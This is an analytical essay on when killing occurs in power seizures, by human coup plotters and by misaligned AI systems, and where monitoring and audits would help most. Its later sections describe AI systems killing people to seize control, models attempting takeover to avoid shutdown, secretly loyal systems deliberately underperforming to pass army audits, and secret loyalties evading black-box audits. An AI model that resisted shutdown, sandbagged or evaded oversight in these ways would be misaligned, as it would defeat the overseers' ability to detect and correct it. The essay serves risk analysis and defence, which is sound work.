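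The Syrian civil war provides some evidence that information makes killing more selective. A CPH Tech Policy Brief on Anita Gohdes's research reports that the government's violence was highly targeted where it left the internet on and used it for surveillance, while more of the violence was indiscriminate where it slowed or cut the connection. Surveillance mattered less where the government had its own people on the ground, as one would expect if surveillance replaces informers.

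More selective repression isn't necessarily milder. Xu (2021), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, compared Chinese counties that adopted digital surveillance at different times. Surveillance led to more targeted arrests and fewer public goods, which fits Xu's theory that rulers who can identify their real opponents have less need to buy off everyone else. Frantz and colleagues found that dictatorships that relied more on digital repression faced fewer protests but used more torture and imprisonment. Both studies predate today's AI, and neither measures what happens just after a takeover.

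The Kikuta model of civilian killings, discussed earlier, shows why better surveillance could increase or reduce deaths. With the numbers used there, a group kills suspects only if it has a 0.6 to 0.8 chance of having caught the right people. If surveillance raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.7, the group starts killing, and if it rises further to 0.9, the group stops. New rulers with mediocre surveillance might therefore be more dangerous than rulers with none.

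That range also depends on how much the rulers lose by killing innocent people. If machines do the killing and the public can't fight back, this loss might fall from 0.3 to 0.05. The lower limit would then drop from 0.6 to 0.2, so the rulers would kill on much weaker evidence.

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, doubt that surveillance can ever find dissidents reliably. Real threats are so rare that even a very accurate system mostly flags innocent people. If ten people in a million are threats and the system is 99 percent accurate, it catches nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 others. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real threats. People also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

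The claim that better AI can't remove the problem of false positives seems too strong. At 99.99 percent accuracy, a system screening a million people would flag about 100 innocent people, few enough to investigate one by one. A government with millions of AI workers could perhaps investigate 10,000. The argument that people adapt is more convincing, because a system trained on past behaviour may not recognise a new kind of plot.

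False alarms are a problem for a government that needs public support, but they don't necessarily save lives either, because a government that feels desperate may arrest or kill everyone on the list. Iran had installed AI-driven cameras to enforce its dress code before the mass protests of January 2026. The cameras didn't stop the protests, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, with a death toll that may have exceeded thirty thousand. Even a regime that was decades old had not replaced open killing with surveillance.

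Surveillance can also provoke the opposition it is meant to prevent. In Nandong's model in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, citizens expect a well-informed government to repress more, which can frighten them into silence. But surveillance can also increase dissent by giving them an opportunity to coordinate.

### Allies the ruler no longer needs

Rulers share power with their allies because the allies could otherwise stage a coup. Duck of Minerva's *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (2016) pointed out that a ruler with autonomous weapons wouldn't have to pay human operators or worry about them becoming dissatisfied. Davidson and colleagues go further and suggest that a coup leader could eventually replace every human supporter, including the closest ones.

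AI could make purges less violent. Once machines have replaced a general's troops, the ruler can retire the general rather than kill him. A group that takes power with AI may also be so small that it has few people to purge.

But the allies may see this coming. In Sudduth's theory, they wait if a coup is at least as likely to succeed later as it is now. Suppose a coup has a 20 percent chance of succeeding today and will have a 2 percent chance once the robots arrive. The allies would do better to attempt it now, even though it will probably fail. The ruler could offer them a rich retirement, but nobody could make the ruler keep paying after the robots arrive. The most dangerous time for both the allies and the ruler might therefore be the months between ordering a robot army and receiving it.

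Relying on human soldiers and police also limits what a ruler can do to the population. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that a government can't do too much harm to the communities its police and soldiers come from, because those forces might overthrow it or let others do so. In the interview, Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society opposed it. Robots have no relatives among the protesters, so if soldiers' reluctance keeps some governments from shooting protesters, automation could make killing more common even when the ruler is in little danger.

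The ruler would still depend on whoever maintains the machines. An engineer who could change whom the robots obey would be a greater threat than any general with a few thousand troops, and replacing the engineer with an AI system would make the ruler depend on that system instead. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" isn't really loyalty, because AI systems have no positive attachment to a regime and don't fear punishment. It also predicts that automation will leave many citizens unemployed and angry, and concludes that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run.

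Robots can serve a ruler without feeling loyal if they reliably follow orders. But nobody knows how to guarantee that very capable AI systems will obey, and a ruler who wrongly trusted them to do so could lose power to them. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* suggests that fear of this might deter some people from attempting a coup.

Researchers who want to date consolidation could no longer rely only on the marker used so far, which is command of armed people. They would also need to know who can change the instructions of armed machines, which could be a handful of people who never appear on a list of ministers.

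### Power that concentrates without a coup

Hadshar also describes an invented scenario in which nobody seizes power. A company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029, and the American government, afraid of China, puts all AI development under a council on which Apex holds three of nine seats. Apex's systems provide the council's security, data analysis and advice. By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. By 2035 the systems of Apex and another company draft most of the council's proposals and filter what its other members read, and the executives could take over openly but don't need to.

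In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, a podcast host, Hadshar imagines a scenario in which elections continue throughout, but political parties use biased AI systems to choose candidates whom the technology companies approve of. Most people have no jobs, so they vote for whoever offers the best state benefits, while a small group decides foreign policy and investment. Qureshi doubts that people would give up political rights they had fought for. Hadshar agrees that countries like the United States probably wouldn't abolish the vote, but thinks it would stop mattering very much.

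This future has no date on which the seizure ends and perhaps no recognisable consolidation phase. It might also be peaceful, for the reason Powell gives about slow shifts in power, which is that opponents may never reach a point when resisting clearly makes sense.

The harm might instead come through neglect. A government that relies on taxes from AI companies has less financial reason to keep its citizens healthy or educated. Davidson and colleagues compare this to the "resource curse", in which governments that rely on revenue from natural resources become less accountable. The analogy is reasonable and has some evidence behind it, but governments in oil-rich countries still need people to run their armies and ministries.

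Power may also stay widely shared. Hadshar accepts that AI might turn out less powerful than expected, that automated research might not give anyone a lasting lead, and that existing laws might be enough to spread the gains. Almost everyone, including most people who are powerful now, would lose from extreme concentration of power and so has good reason to prevent it. Whether they could act in time depends partly on how fast things change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while elections and legislatures kept to their usual schedules.

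A gradual concentration of power could still end violently. Hadshar notes that a power grab might be the last step, after most power has moved to a few people. If so, any killing would start late, when the victims were least able to resist.

### Lock-in

Every dictatorship so far has been vulnerable to the dictator's death, strikes, mutiny or foreign invasion. Hadshar argues that AI could remove each of these threats. Strikes and uprisings would not threaten a ruler if machines did all the work and the fighting, and AI systems could continue to pursue the ruler's goals after the ruler's death.

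Foreign states would be the last check on such a group. *AI-enabled coups*, a post announcing the Davidson report, suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup in the leading AI country first. If only one power were left, nobody could invade it or show that another system worked better. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar adds that several powers could also have AI systems enforce a permanent division of the world among them, though Hadshar isn't sure this will be technically possible.

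Lock-in is the most speculative step in the argument because it has never happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing over authority doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment. One must also show that people have lost every realistic way to regain their influence. Even a ruler who controlled every robot in one country wouldn't meet that standard while other countries could intervene.

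If lock-in happened, it might reduce political killing. Hadshar raises the argument that autocrats repress people partly to stay in power, so a ruler who could never lose power would have no rational reason to torture dissidents or ban free speech. Spite and fanatical beliefs would remain as motives. Hadshar doesn't find this argument especially compelling, and the historical cases also give reason to doubt it. Stalin had no serious rival at home during the purges of 1937, and most of Hitler's victims could never have threatened him.

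Secure control could be the worst phase even if most years were peaceful, because it would last so long. Suppose a secure ruler has a 1 percent chance each year of starting a mass killing. The chance of at least one is about 18 percent over twenty years and about 87 percent over two hundred. Past rulers usually died or lost power long before the risk could build up this much.

The calculation assumes the risk stays the same every year, which may be wrong for a government run by AI systems with fixed goals. If those goals ruled out mass killing, the risk might stay near zero for centuries. If they required it, the killing would probably start early, and nobody would be able to stop it.

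## When people would die in a takeover by AI systems

In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems seize power for themselves, against their developers' intentions. They might eventually need no people, even as subjects, so such a takeover could kill far more people than any coup, and at a different stage.

Nobody can measure this, because no such takeover has happened. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that science has no method for working out the odds. All the figures researchers give are judgments.

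The most useful estimates for working out when people would die come from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, because they separate deaths by cause. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Redwood Research, 2025), he guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all living people on average, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. He defines takeover as AI systems holding effectively all power with no human group controlling them, and extinction as everyone being dead within 300 years as a result.

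### Deaths by cause and phase

AI systems might kill people to win power or to keep it, and failed takeovers could also kill many people. Once in control, they might build factories and power plants so fast that the oceans boil, which would kill people as a side effect. Training might also give them goals that involve killing people or changing them in ways as bad as death.

| Cause of death | When | Chance that it kills everyone | Average share of people killed |
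|---|---|---|---|
| Struggle for power | Before control is secure | 5% | 25% |
| Industrial expansion | After | 15% | 30% |
| Hostility to people | Mostly after | 4% | 4–8% |

The figures in the first row apply only to takeovers in which expansion doesn't kill everyone. The last column adds up to more than half because the causes overlap, so the same person can be counted under more than one.

These guesses partly support the claim about consolidation. About four-fifths of the extinction risk (19 of 24 points) comes from expansion and hostility, and most deaths from these causes would probably occur after people could no longer fight back. Expected deaths are more evenly divided. Greenblatt expects half of humanity to die. If the struggle for power killed a quarter of humanity in every takeover, including those in which expansion later killed the rest, half of these expected deaths would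 occur before control was secure and half afterwards.

Greenblatt doesn't say how long each phase would last, so the monthly death rate could be higher in either. He also groups killing to win power with killing to keep it. His figures therefore can't show whether consolidation would be worse than the seizure.

### Whether expansion would kill people

The figure for expansion depends on how much an AI would care about people. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach in space. An AI that cared even slightly about human survival might therefore spare them.

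He puts the chance that the AI has at least a tiny motive to spare people at 85 percent. The motive could come from the AI's own goals, or from others who would reward it for sparing people, such as alien civilisations. But he sees a 20 percent chance that a tiny motive wouldn't be enough, because the AI was impatient, was racing other AI systems or never got round to sparing them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 percent chance that people survive for this reason. After small adjustments for stronger motives and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly, he puts the chance that expansion kills a large share of people at 25 percent, including the 15 percent chance that it kills everyone.

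Nate Soares disagrees about the motive, arguing in *But why would the AI kill us?* that making an AI care even slightly about people is almost as hard as making it share human goals in general. A commenter on Greenblatt's post adds that a billionth of the reachable universe could be a galaxy, and that an AI with a slight preference for people might prefer the galaxy to keeping them alive. Greenblatt replies that he has in mind an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources to spare people, however many resources it had. Nobody knows which kind of preference training would produce.

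In the same discussion, Greenblatt later moved somewhat towards the critics' view, raising his estimate of the chance that expansion kills most people to about 35 percent and the chance of near-extinction to about 25 percent. If his other guesses stayed the same, about 85 percent of the extinction risk would come after control was secure. His estimates have moved both up and down. In comments under Soares's post, he gave estimates from 50 percent down to 20 percent for the chance that a takeover kills more than 99 percent of people.

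### Why weaker systems might kill more

Greenblatt expects less powerful AI systems to kill a larger share of people during the struggle for control. A vastly superior system could win whatever people did, so it would gain little by killing them. A system with a small advantage would be at risk from missile strikes, sabotage or a rival AI built to stop it. It might also win only partial control at first, and killing most people could then make its position safer. As in the claim about consolidation, the motive for killing disappears as control becomes secure.

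Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a similar argument in reply to Soares. Weak AI systems might threaten people to make them back down and then carry out the threats, or they might kill people because they had no other way to be sure that people were harmless. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation of AI systems could guard against people almost perfectly using less than a trillionth of its resources.

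Soares answers that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them may be easier than watching them forever. Powell's comparison between guarding against a rival and eliminating it applies here. An AI that already had a huge industry could guard people with a small share of its resources, so Christiano seems right about the long run. Soares's argument is stronger for the first months, before the AI has built the guards.

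An AI that expects to be shut down could also be more dangerous than one that can wait. *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), a forum post, notes that companies usually shut models down fairly soon. A model that expects this, which is a declining power in Powell's terms, has a reason to attempt a takeover even if it will probably fail, and it would need violence or blackmail. A model that has escaped its developers can wait and improve.

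Readers of the post also answered a poll. Their median estimates were a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to mass loss of life and a 15 percent chance that it would disempower people without mass loss of life. Only twelve people answered the first question and even fewer answered the second, so the poll is very weak evidence.

An AI system that is still weak may also have reason not to kill people. Greenblatt points to *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which AI systems gain power gradually. In that scenario, killing people early would only have provoked a stronger response, and killing them at the end made almost no difference to whether the takeover succeeded. He also notes that human coups are surprisingly bloodless and thinks this partly carries over to AI. Other commenters reply that coup leaders fear foreign sanctions and want a population to rule, while an AI might care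 about neither.

A bloodless coup can still be followed by violence, as in Argentina and Myanmar. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, compares a sudden AI takeover with Chile's 1973 coup and the repression after it. Chin also notes that people who argue such a takeover could happen rarely spell out the physical steps, which makes it hard to check how many deaths it would require.

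A takeover by AI systems might require very few deaths. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a 2025 article by the Existential Risk Observatory, gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in May 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was about 0.01 percent of the country's nine million people, not counting the soldiers who had died in the fighting. Over the next few years, the Germans killed about 100,000 Dutch Jews. The article argues that AI systems could likewise take control with few deaths and cause human extinction at any time afterwards.

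### When AI systems fight one another

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between AI systems. An unchallenged AI loses almost nothing by expanding a few days later. But if several systems are fighting over the same resources, the one that expands a few days sooner may end up with a much larger share. Each system then has a reason to seize the land and energy that people depend on, even if all of them would prefer to leave people alone.

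The systems could agree to divide the resources instead. But their relative power might shift very quickly, and by Powell's reasoning such shifts make peaceful deals hard to keep. Soares expects little of this fighting, because he thinks a single AI could soon gain a decisive advantage.

A system that fears a rival may also choose a cruder plan, such as starting a nuclear war. One commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that an AI with enough working robots might do this, since radiation and famine hurt people more than machines. Greenblatt guesses that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

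Deaths in a war between AI systems would be as hard to assign to a phase as the killings under Argentina's junta, because people would already have lost to the AI systems, but no AI system would yet be safe from the others. The deaths belong to the secure control phase if the AI systems count as one ruler, and to the consolidation phase if each counts separately.

This could change how Greenblatt's figures should be read, because he lists a race between AI systems among the reasons expansion might kill everyone. If such races accounted for more than about 7 of his 15 points, most of the extinction risk would come before any AI was secure. He doesn't estimate how much of the risk comes from races.

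### Few deaths or nearly everyone

Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a set of forum posts, replied to Greenblatt in 2026. Levin expects AI to kill either relatively few people or nearly all of them, with these odds:

| Outcome | Levin's estimate |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of people killed | 63% |
| Between 1% and 99% killed | 8% |
| Extinction, or a tiny group kept as if in a zoo | 29% |

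The table covers all futures with superintelligence, including those in which AI never takes over. If AI does take over, Levin expects about 89 percent of people to die, while Greenblatt expects 50 percent. You get the 89 percent figure if you count the last two rows as the takeovers and assume that half of people die in the middle row, since (4 + 29)/37 is about 0.89. On that reading, nearly all the futures with few deaths involve no takeover, and almost four-fifths of takeovers leave nobody or almost nobody alive.

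Levin mainly argues that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, people wouldn't just stand by and die. Either they would defeat the AI before it became too strong, or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. Levin adds that defences often hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds, and an army can protect civilians from massacre until it loses.

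Another argument is that killing about half of humanity would take an unlikely combination of abilities and aims. Levin compares AI takeovers to plane crashes, which tend to kill nobody or everybody on board. Levin also doubts that a hostile AI would weigh the downsides as carefully as Greenblatt assumes, because today's models defy people mostly after slipping into a deluded or malicious persona.

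If Levin is right about resistance, much more of the killing would come before the AI was secure, and the claim about consolidation would fit AI takeovers better than it does on Greenblatt's figures. However, resistance is a reason to kill people only while it can do damage. If the AI already had complete control when the oceans began to boil, it could ignore the resistance or move people into shelters, as Greenblatt suggests. The comparison with plane crashes is also weak, because passengers all suffer the same impact, while people are spread across the planet. Disasters of intermediate size do happen, such as the Black Death, which killed somewhere between a third and a half of Europeans.

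### While AI systems still need people

AI systems might also spare people because they need human labour. Greenblatt mentions that killing fewer people could help an AI keep human allies during a transition. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND writes that his team concluded extinction would be very hard to bring about. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors. To kill them too, an AI would have to keep working after society had collapsed, without anyone to maintain its power supply.

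Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, similarly argued in January 2026 that an AI that killed everyone before it could build and repair its own chips, power plants and robots would destroy itself too. But she thinks AI systems could firmly control the world while still relying on people for some physical tasks. Extinction might then come well after the takeover.

The length of the gap is very uncertain. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Ajeya Cotra says AI will more likely than not be able to sustain itself within ten years. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within twenty years at less than 10 percent, and his median estimate is fifty years. He expects robots to remain too fragile and too expensive to repair, and thinks much of the knowledge needed to run chip factories exists only in workers' heads.

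An AI could depend on human workers without needing most of humanity. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people. Even 50 million would be well under 1 percent of humanity, so an AI could kill nearly everyone else and keep its workforce. If the number it needed fell to a few thousand, it might be able to coerce or recruit all of them.

The workers would have some power as long as they could shut down the machines. They would lose it as robots replaced them, so like the allies of a ruler who has ordered a robot army, they would have a reason to act against the AI early. The AI would have a reason to hide how soon it could do without them. This standoff could last for decades if Lee is right about robots. If Cotra is right, it might end within a few years of a takeover, or robots might have replaced the workers before the takeover began.

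## Where monitoring would do most good

The most violent phase of a takeover isn't necessarily the best one to monitor. Monitoring helps only if somebody can still act on what it finds, and by the time killing is at its worst, the people who could have stopped it may be dead, in prison or out of office.

A rough way to compare the phases is to multiply the chance of noticing the danger by the chance that someone can still act and by the harm that acting would prevent. The numbers in this table are invented, with the total harm the takeover would eventually cause set at 100.

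| Phase | Chance of noticing | Chance that someone can act | Harm averted | Value of watching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the seizure | 0.2 | 0.8 | 100 | 16 |
| Consolidation | 0.7 | 0.3 | 80 | 16.8 |
| Secure control | 0.95 | 0.02 | 60 | 1.1 |

A plot is hard to spot before the seizure, but the police or a company's board may be able to stop it. During consolidation, everyone knows that something has happened, but perhaps only a few generals or a foreign state could reverse it. Once the new rulers are secure, the harm may be obvious but almost impossible to prevent, as Peng Dehuai found during the Great Leap Forward.

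With these numbers, monitoring consolidation is very slightly more valuable than monitoring the period before the seizure. The two are equally valuable when the chance of acting during consolidation is about 0.29, and AI could push the chance below that. If robot soldiers reduced it from 0.3 to 0.1, the value of monitoring consolidation would fall to 5.6, and monitoring effort should shift to the earlier period.

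The amount of killing during consolidation affects the value of monitoring less than one might expect. In the table, the seizure causes 20 units of harm, consolidation another 20 and secure control 60. Suppose instead that the seizure caused 5, consolidation 75 and secure control 20. Acting at the start of consolidation would then prevent 95 units, which raises the value of monitoring consolidation from 16.8 to about 20. But if AI had cut the chance of acting to 0.1, that value would be only 6.7. Monitoring before the seizure would still be worth 16, because stopping a plot also prevents all the later killing.

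The table also gives monitoring credit for things that people would notice anyway, such as tanks outside parliament. Suppose that without monitoring the chance of noticing would be 0.05 before the seizure and 0.6 during consolidation. Monitoring then adds 0.15 to that chance before the seizure, which is worth 12, and 0.1 during consolidation, which is worth 2.4.

Early monitoring will still miss most plots, so it makes sense to keep watching afterwards. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, which are the main weakness of today's warning systems.

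### The record of existing forecasts

The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25* (2024) ranks 168 countries by the risk of a new mass killing, in which an armed group kills at least 1,000 civilians within a year because they belong to a particular group. Goldsmith and Butcher's *Genocide Forecasting* (2017) checked an earlier list of the 15 countries most at risk of genocide or political mass murder between 2011 and 2015. For coups, *Political Fragility* (2024), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), trained a model on data up to 2019 and tested it on the next three years.

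| Forecast | Events in the listed countries | Listed countries with no event |
|---|---|---|
| Early Warning Project, top 30 | About two-thirds of new mass killings | 28 or 29 in a typical year |
| Goldsmith and Butcher, top 15 | A third to a half, depending on the measure | 11 to 14 over five years |
| *Political Fragility*, top 25 | 9 of the 10 countries that had coups | 16 over three years |

These are respectable results for such rare events. New mass killings begin in only about two countries a year, and thirty countries picked at random would include less than a fifth of the cases. But most of the countries on each list were false alarms.

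False alarms are hard to avoid when events are rare. Ulfelder (2011), in *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, gives the example of a forecast that is 95 percent accurate. If it flagged twelve countries, a war would begin in only five. Real forecasts do worse. Predictive Heuristics' *How are coups measured?* reports tests of a coup model on the years 2010 to 2019. About 81 percent of the time, the model gave a higher risk to a country that was about to have a coup attempt than to one that wasn't. Even so, only about one alarm in twenty was correct on average, compared with about one in eighty for random guesses.

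A country can also rank high while its estimated risk is low. The Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for a New Intrastate Mass Killing* (2025) ranked India fourth but estimated its risk at only 7.5 percent, according to The Wire's *India among top countries at risk of mass atrocities*.

Forecasts are better at identifying which countries are dangerous than when violence will happen. The IMF's model mainly picks up lasting differences between countries, such as poverty and weak government. The Early Warning Project's list for 2024–25 came out in December 2024 and used data from 2023. That lag is too long for a consolidation phase that lasts weeks or months, or for a burst of killing as short as Chile's.

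Some forecasters update more often. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) revises its forecasts of deaths in armed conflict during the year. PRIO (2025) reports that it used its model to correctly predict seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. This was probably easier than predicting new violence, since many of the deadliest countries were already at war.

Forecasts have occasionally given useful warning before a seizure of power. The Central African Republic ranked first on the list that Goldsmith and Butcher checked, which used data ending in 2010. Rebels took the capital in 2013, and mass killing followed. Goldsmith and Butcher note that the International Crisis Group, which relies on expert judgement, began to express serious concern only after the takeover.

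A correct warning may still achieve nothing. The Early Warning Project's report describes mass killings in Myanmar, South Sudan and Ethiopia, and says that warnings in such cases haven't led to enough early action. The weak point was often the chance that someone would act (see the table at the start of this section), and a better forecast wouldn't have fixed that.

AI-enabled power grabs are even harder to forecast, because there are no past cases to learn from. Ordinary coup models would probably give the lowest risk to rich democracies, including the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project covering 150 countries, found that military influence in government was the strongest predictor. Its models missed both the assault on the US Capitol in January 2021 and the storming of Brazil's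 government buildings two years later. Anyone trying to prevent an AI-enabled coup will have to monitor directly who controls the AI systems.

### Signs to look for

The risk factors that Davidson and colleagues describe (singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access) can all leave traces before anyone seizes power. Most of these traces could also have innocent explanations.

| Phase | Sign | Possible innocent reason |
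|---|---|---|
| Before the seizure | An executive or official uses the strongest model without safeguards or logs | Protecting trade secrets or military plans |
| Before the seizure | Much of a company's computing power goes to a project that few employees know about | An unannounced product |
| Before the seizure | AI replaces staff who could refuse an order or report it | Lower costs |
| Before the seizure | Military robots obey one person, with no second approval | Speed in a war |
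| Before the seizure or during consolidation | Auditors lose their access | Fear of leaks |
| Consolidation | The rulers dismiss commanders, or engineers who can shut down the machines | Misconduct |
| Secure control | Nobody outside the ruling group can change whom the machines obey | Hardly any |

Some of these signs are already common. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes a large majority of the code that goes into the company's products and systems. Companies have obvious commercial reasons to automate this work. It would be more worrying if no human could any longer read the code, object to it and tell somebody outside the project.

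Unrestricted access is similarly ambiguous. Keeping a model that can design weapons away from the public and most employees is sensible. But Davidson and colleagues point out that a chief executive might demand an exemption from the restrictions, perhaps by arguing that monitoring slows work. So it helps to know who has an exemption and who approved it.

Several signs together are much stronger evidence than one. As another invented example, suppose one company in a thousand is hiding a plot, and that each sign appears in half of the companies with a plot and a tenth of those without. A company with one sign has about a 0.5 percent chance of hiding a plot, and a company with three has about an 11 percent chance if the signs are independent. Often they won't be, because a company that is cutting costs may dismiss researchers and auditors at the same time.

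Even an 11 percent chance is a poor reason to arrest anyone, but it is enough to justify sending in auditors or suspending someone's special access for a week, because those steps do little harm if the alarm is false.

During consolidation, the dismissal of a general is as ambiguous as any other purge. In an army of robots, monitors would learn more by testing whether the emergency shutdown still works and who can use it. Once the rulers' control is secure, monitors can mostly just record what happens. Those records may still help refugees, or be used in trials if the rulers ever fall.

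### Rules and audits

Davidson and colleagues recommend setting rules for how people may use AI, enforcing them technically, and spreading power over AI among many people.

The rules would go into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its AI to behave, and into contracts between AI companies and governments. AI systems would have to follow the law and refuse to help anyone get around security or insert a secret loyalty. Government AI would not serve a political party's interests. Such rules also make monitoring easier. If a company requires logs for every use of its strongest model, an executive who switches off logging has clearly broken a rule, and employees don't have to guess at the motive.

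In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may disagree about what is legal, and an AI system would have to decide which to obey. Rules that make AI refuse too often would be burdensome to follow and easy for an ambitious leader to remove.

A system also can't always recognise a plot from a single conversation. Lobbying is legal, and someone looking for flaws in military software may be trying to fix them. Davidson and colleagues therefore want companies to keep logs and review patterns over many sessions, taking into account each user's job.

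Executives are the most dangerous insiders, so security has to work against them too. Different teams could control different stages of development, and several people could review all the code. Developers could store a digital fingerprint of the finished model, a short string calculated from its internal numbers, in several places. If anybody altered the model later, its fingerprint would no longer match the stored copies. But this check can't detect a secret loyalty that was already in the model when developers took the fingerprint.

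Finding these loyalties requires an audit for hidden objectives. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to have access to the model's internals, its training data and ideally its training code. Questioning the model from outside may not be enough, since *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that some secret loyalties can escape such audits.

### Why an audit at purchase may be too late

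Davidson and colleagues argue that the crucial time to prevent secret loyalties may be long before an army buys its AI. The army will presumably test the AI carefully first, but by then secretly loyal research systems may already have given later systems the same loyalty and put a great deal of effort into helping them pass the army's tests.

Suppose an executive compromises the research systems in January, those systems finish the next generation in July, and the army tests that generation a year later. The army's auditors would then be testing eighteen months after the compromise. They may also have weaker AI than the company, or depend on the company's own systems to do the testing. A secretly loyal system could perform badly on purpose so that outsiders underestimate its abilities.

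Audits therefore matter most for systems used inside AI companies, particularly for research, including models that the public never sees. Davidson and colleagues also recommend giving auditors and employees access to the strongest research AI, so that nobody can build a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to detect.

The same audits could help against AI systems with aims that nobody intended. Davidson and colleagues suggest that plotters might unknowingly use such systems to stage a coup. The plotters could hold power until the systems took it from them.

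### Keeping the ability to act after a seizure

Other countermeasures would make it easier to resist after a seizure. Different officers could command separate groups of robots, or large groups could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto illegal orders. Robots could have an off-switch that didn't depend on the AI's judgement. More speculatively, Davidson and colleagues suggest that armies could ban fully autonomous weapons from firing on their own country's citizens.

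In the invented example, measures that raised the chance of acting during consolidation from 0.1 back to 0.3 would be worth 11.2, even if nobody noticed the danger sooner. But an off-switch helps only if someone other than the coup leader can use it.

Governments could also buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised supplier couldn't take over the whole army. The suppliers would need to be independent of each other, because if they all used the same company's AI to design their robots, that company could compromise every supplier.

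Even independent suppliers might not prevent a power grab. With three equal suppliers, each would provide a third of the robots, and Davidson thinks a tenth could be enough to seize power if the rest did nothing. The other suppliers' robots would have to be able to intervene, and their commanders would have to be willing to order it.

A single national AI project would make many of these measures harder. No other project would be good enough to check its work, and a hidden loyalty or software flaw could spread to the whole government. Davidson and colleagues accept that centralising development might reduce other dangers, such as theft by foreign spies. If a government does centralise development, they want legislators, courts and ideally allied countries to oversee the project.

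### What companies disclose about their own leaders

Outsiders can use few of these measures if they don't know what a company's leaders can do with its models. Companies publish a good deal about other dangers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) begins with sabotage by the company's own models, and its *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) describes cases in which people abused those models. But a company could report fully on both subjects without revealing which executives can use a model with no safeguards or logs.

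There is more public information about who can check the leaders' claims. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it had shown technical employees and an internal team that tests risk reports the passages it removed from a public one. In its *Voluntary Commitments*, the company describes an anonymous channel for employees to report breaches of its safety policy, and promises to protect them from retaliation. These arrangements are useful, but they would work against a chief executive only if the complaint reached someone the chief executive couldn't fire.

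Outside checks also exist, but they work only if someone uses them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports. The Next Web reported that the Trust hadn't asked for one.

Some outside reviews have happened anyway. For its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, saw unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk. The review covers the danger from AI that automates research. Such automation would also make secret loyalties easier to insert. Auditors are much more useful when they can publish such disagreements instead of only complaining to management.

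Legislators have had less success. A letter from a member of the US House of Representatives (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) lists questions that Anthropic had not fully answered about security incidents, including whether the three known incidents were the only ones. The questions were about how models had behaved, and legislators would probably find it even harder to get answers about executives.

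Other companies may disclose less than Anthropic. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for industry-leading transparency, but recommends that it strengthen its safeguards for military use and reverse its retreat from commitments to pause development.

That retreat matters because, if the law holds a company to its own safety policy, the company may be able to lower the legal standard by rewriting the policy. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses twelve such policies against 65 criteria, notes that legislators have begun to build them into reporting requirements.

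A president who misused a secret AI project could classify the evidence. Davidson and colleagues therefore want several legislators from every major party to get information on how the government uses its most powerful AI, even when the public can't.

### How monitoring could backfire

Monitoring might cause a power grab to happen sooner. A plotter who learns that auditors are coming next month has a reason to act this week, just as a militia may attack before its position gets worse. Public forecasts could have a similar effect. The IMF paper doesn't name countries that had a high predicted risk but no coup, because of the sensitivities involved.

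It is safer to start monitoring before anyone has the means to seize power. An executive who learns of a new audit while AI still can't help much with a coup has nothing to gain by attempting one early. This lack of incentive is a good reason to agree with Davidson and colleagues that protections must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully assist with a coup. An audit that is already routine also looks less like an accusation than one that starts during a crisis.

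The person being watched may also remove the monitors. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could undo many of their proposals, but they expect some to survive. A government can't change a supplier's terms of service by itself, and other powerful people would resist losing their access to information. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that many potential plotters would seize power if it were easy but wouldn't spend years dismantling safeguards first.

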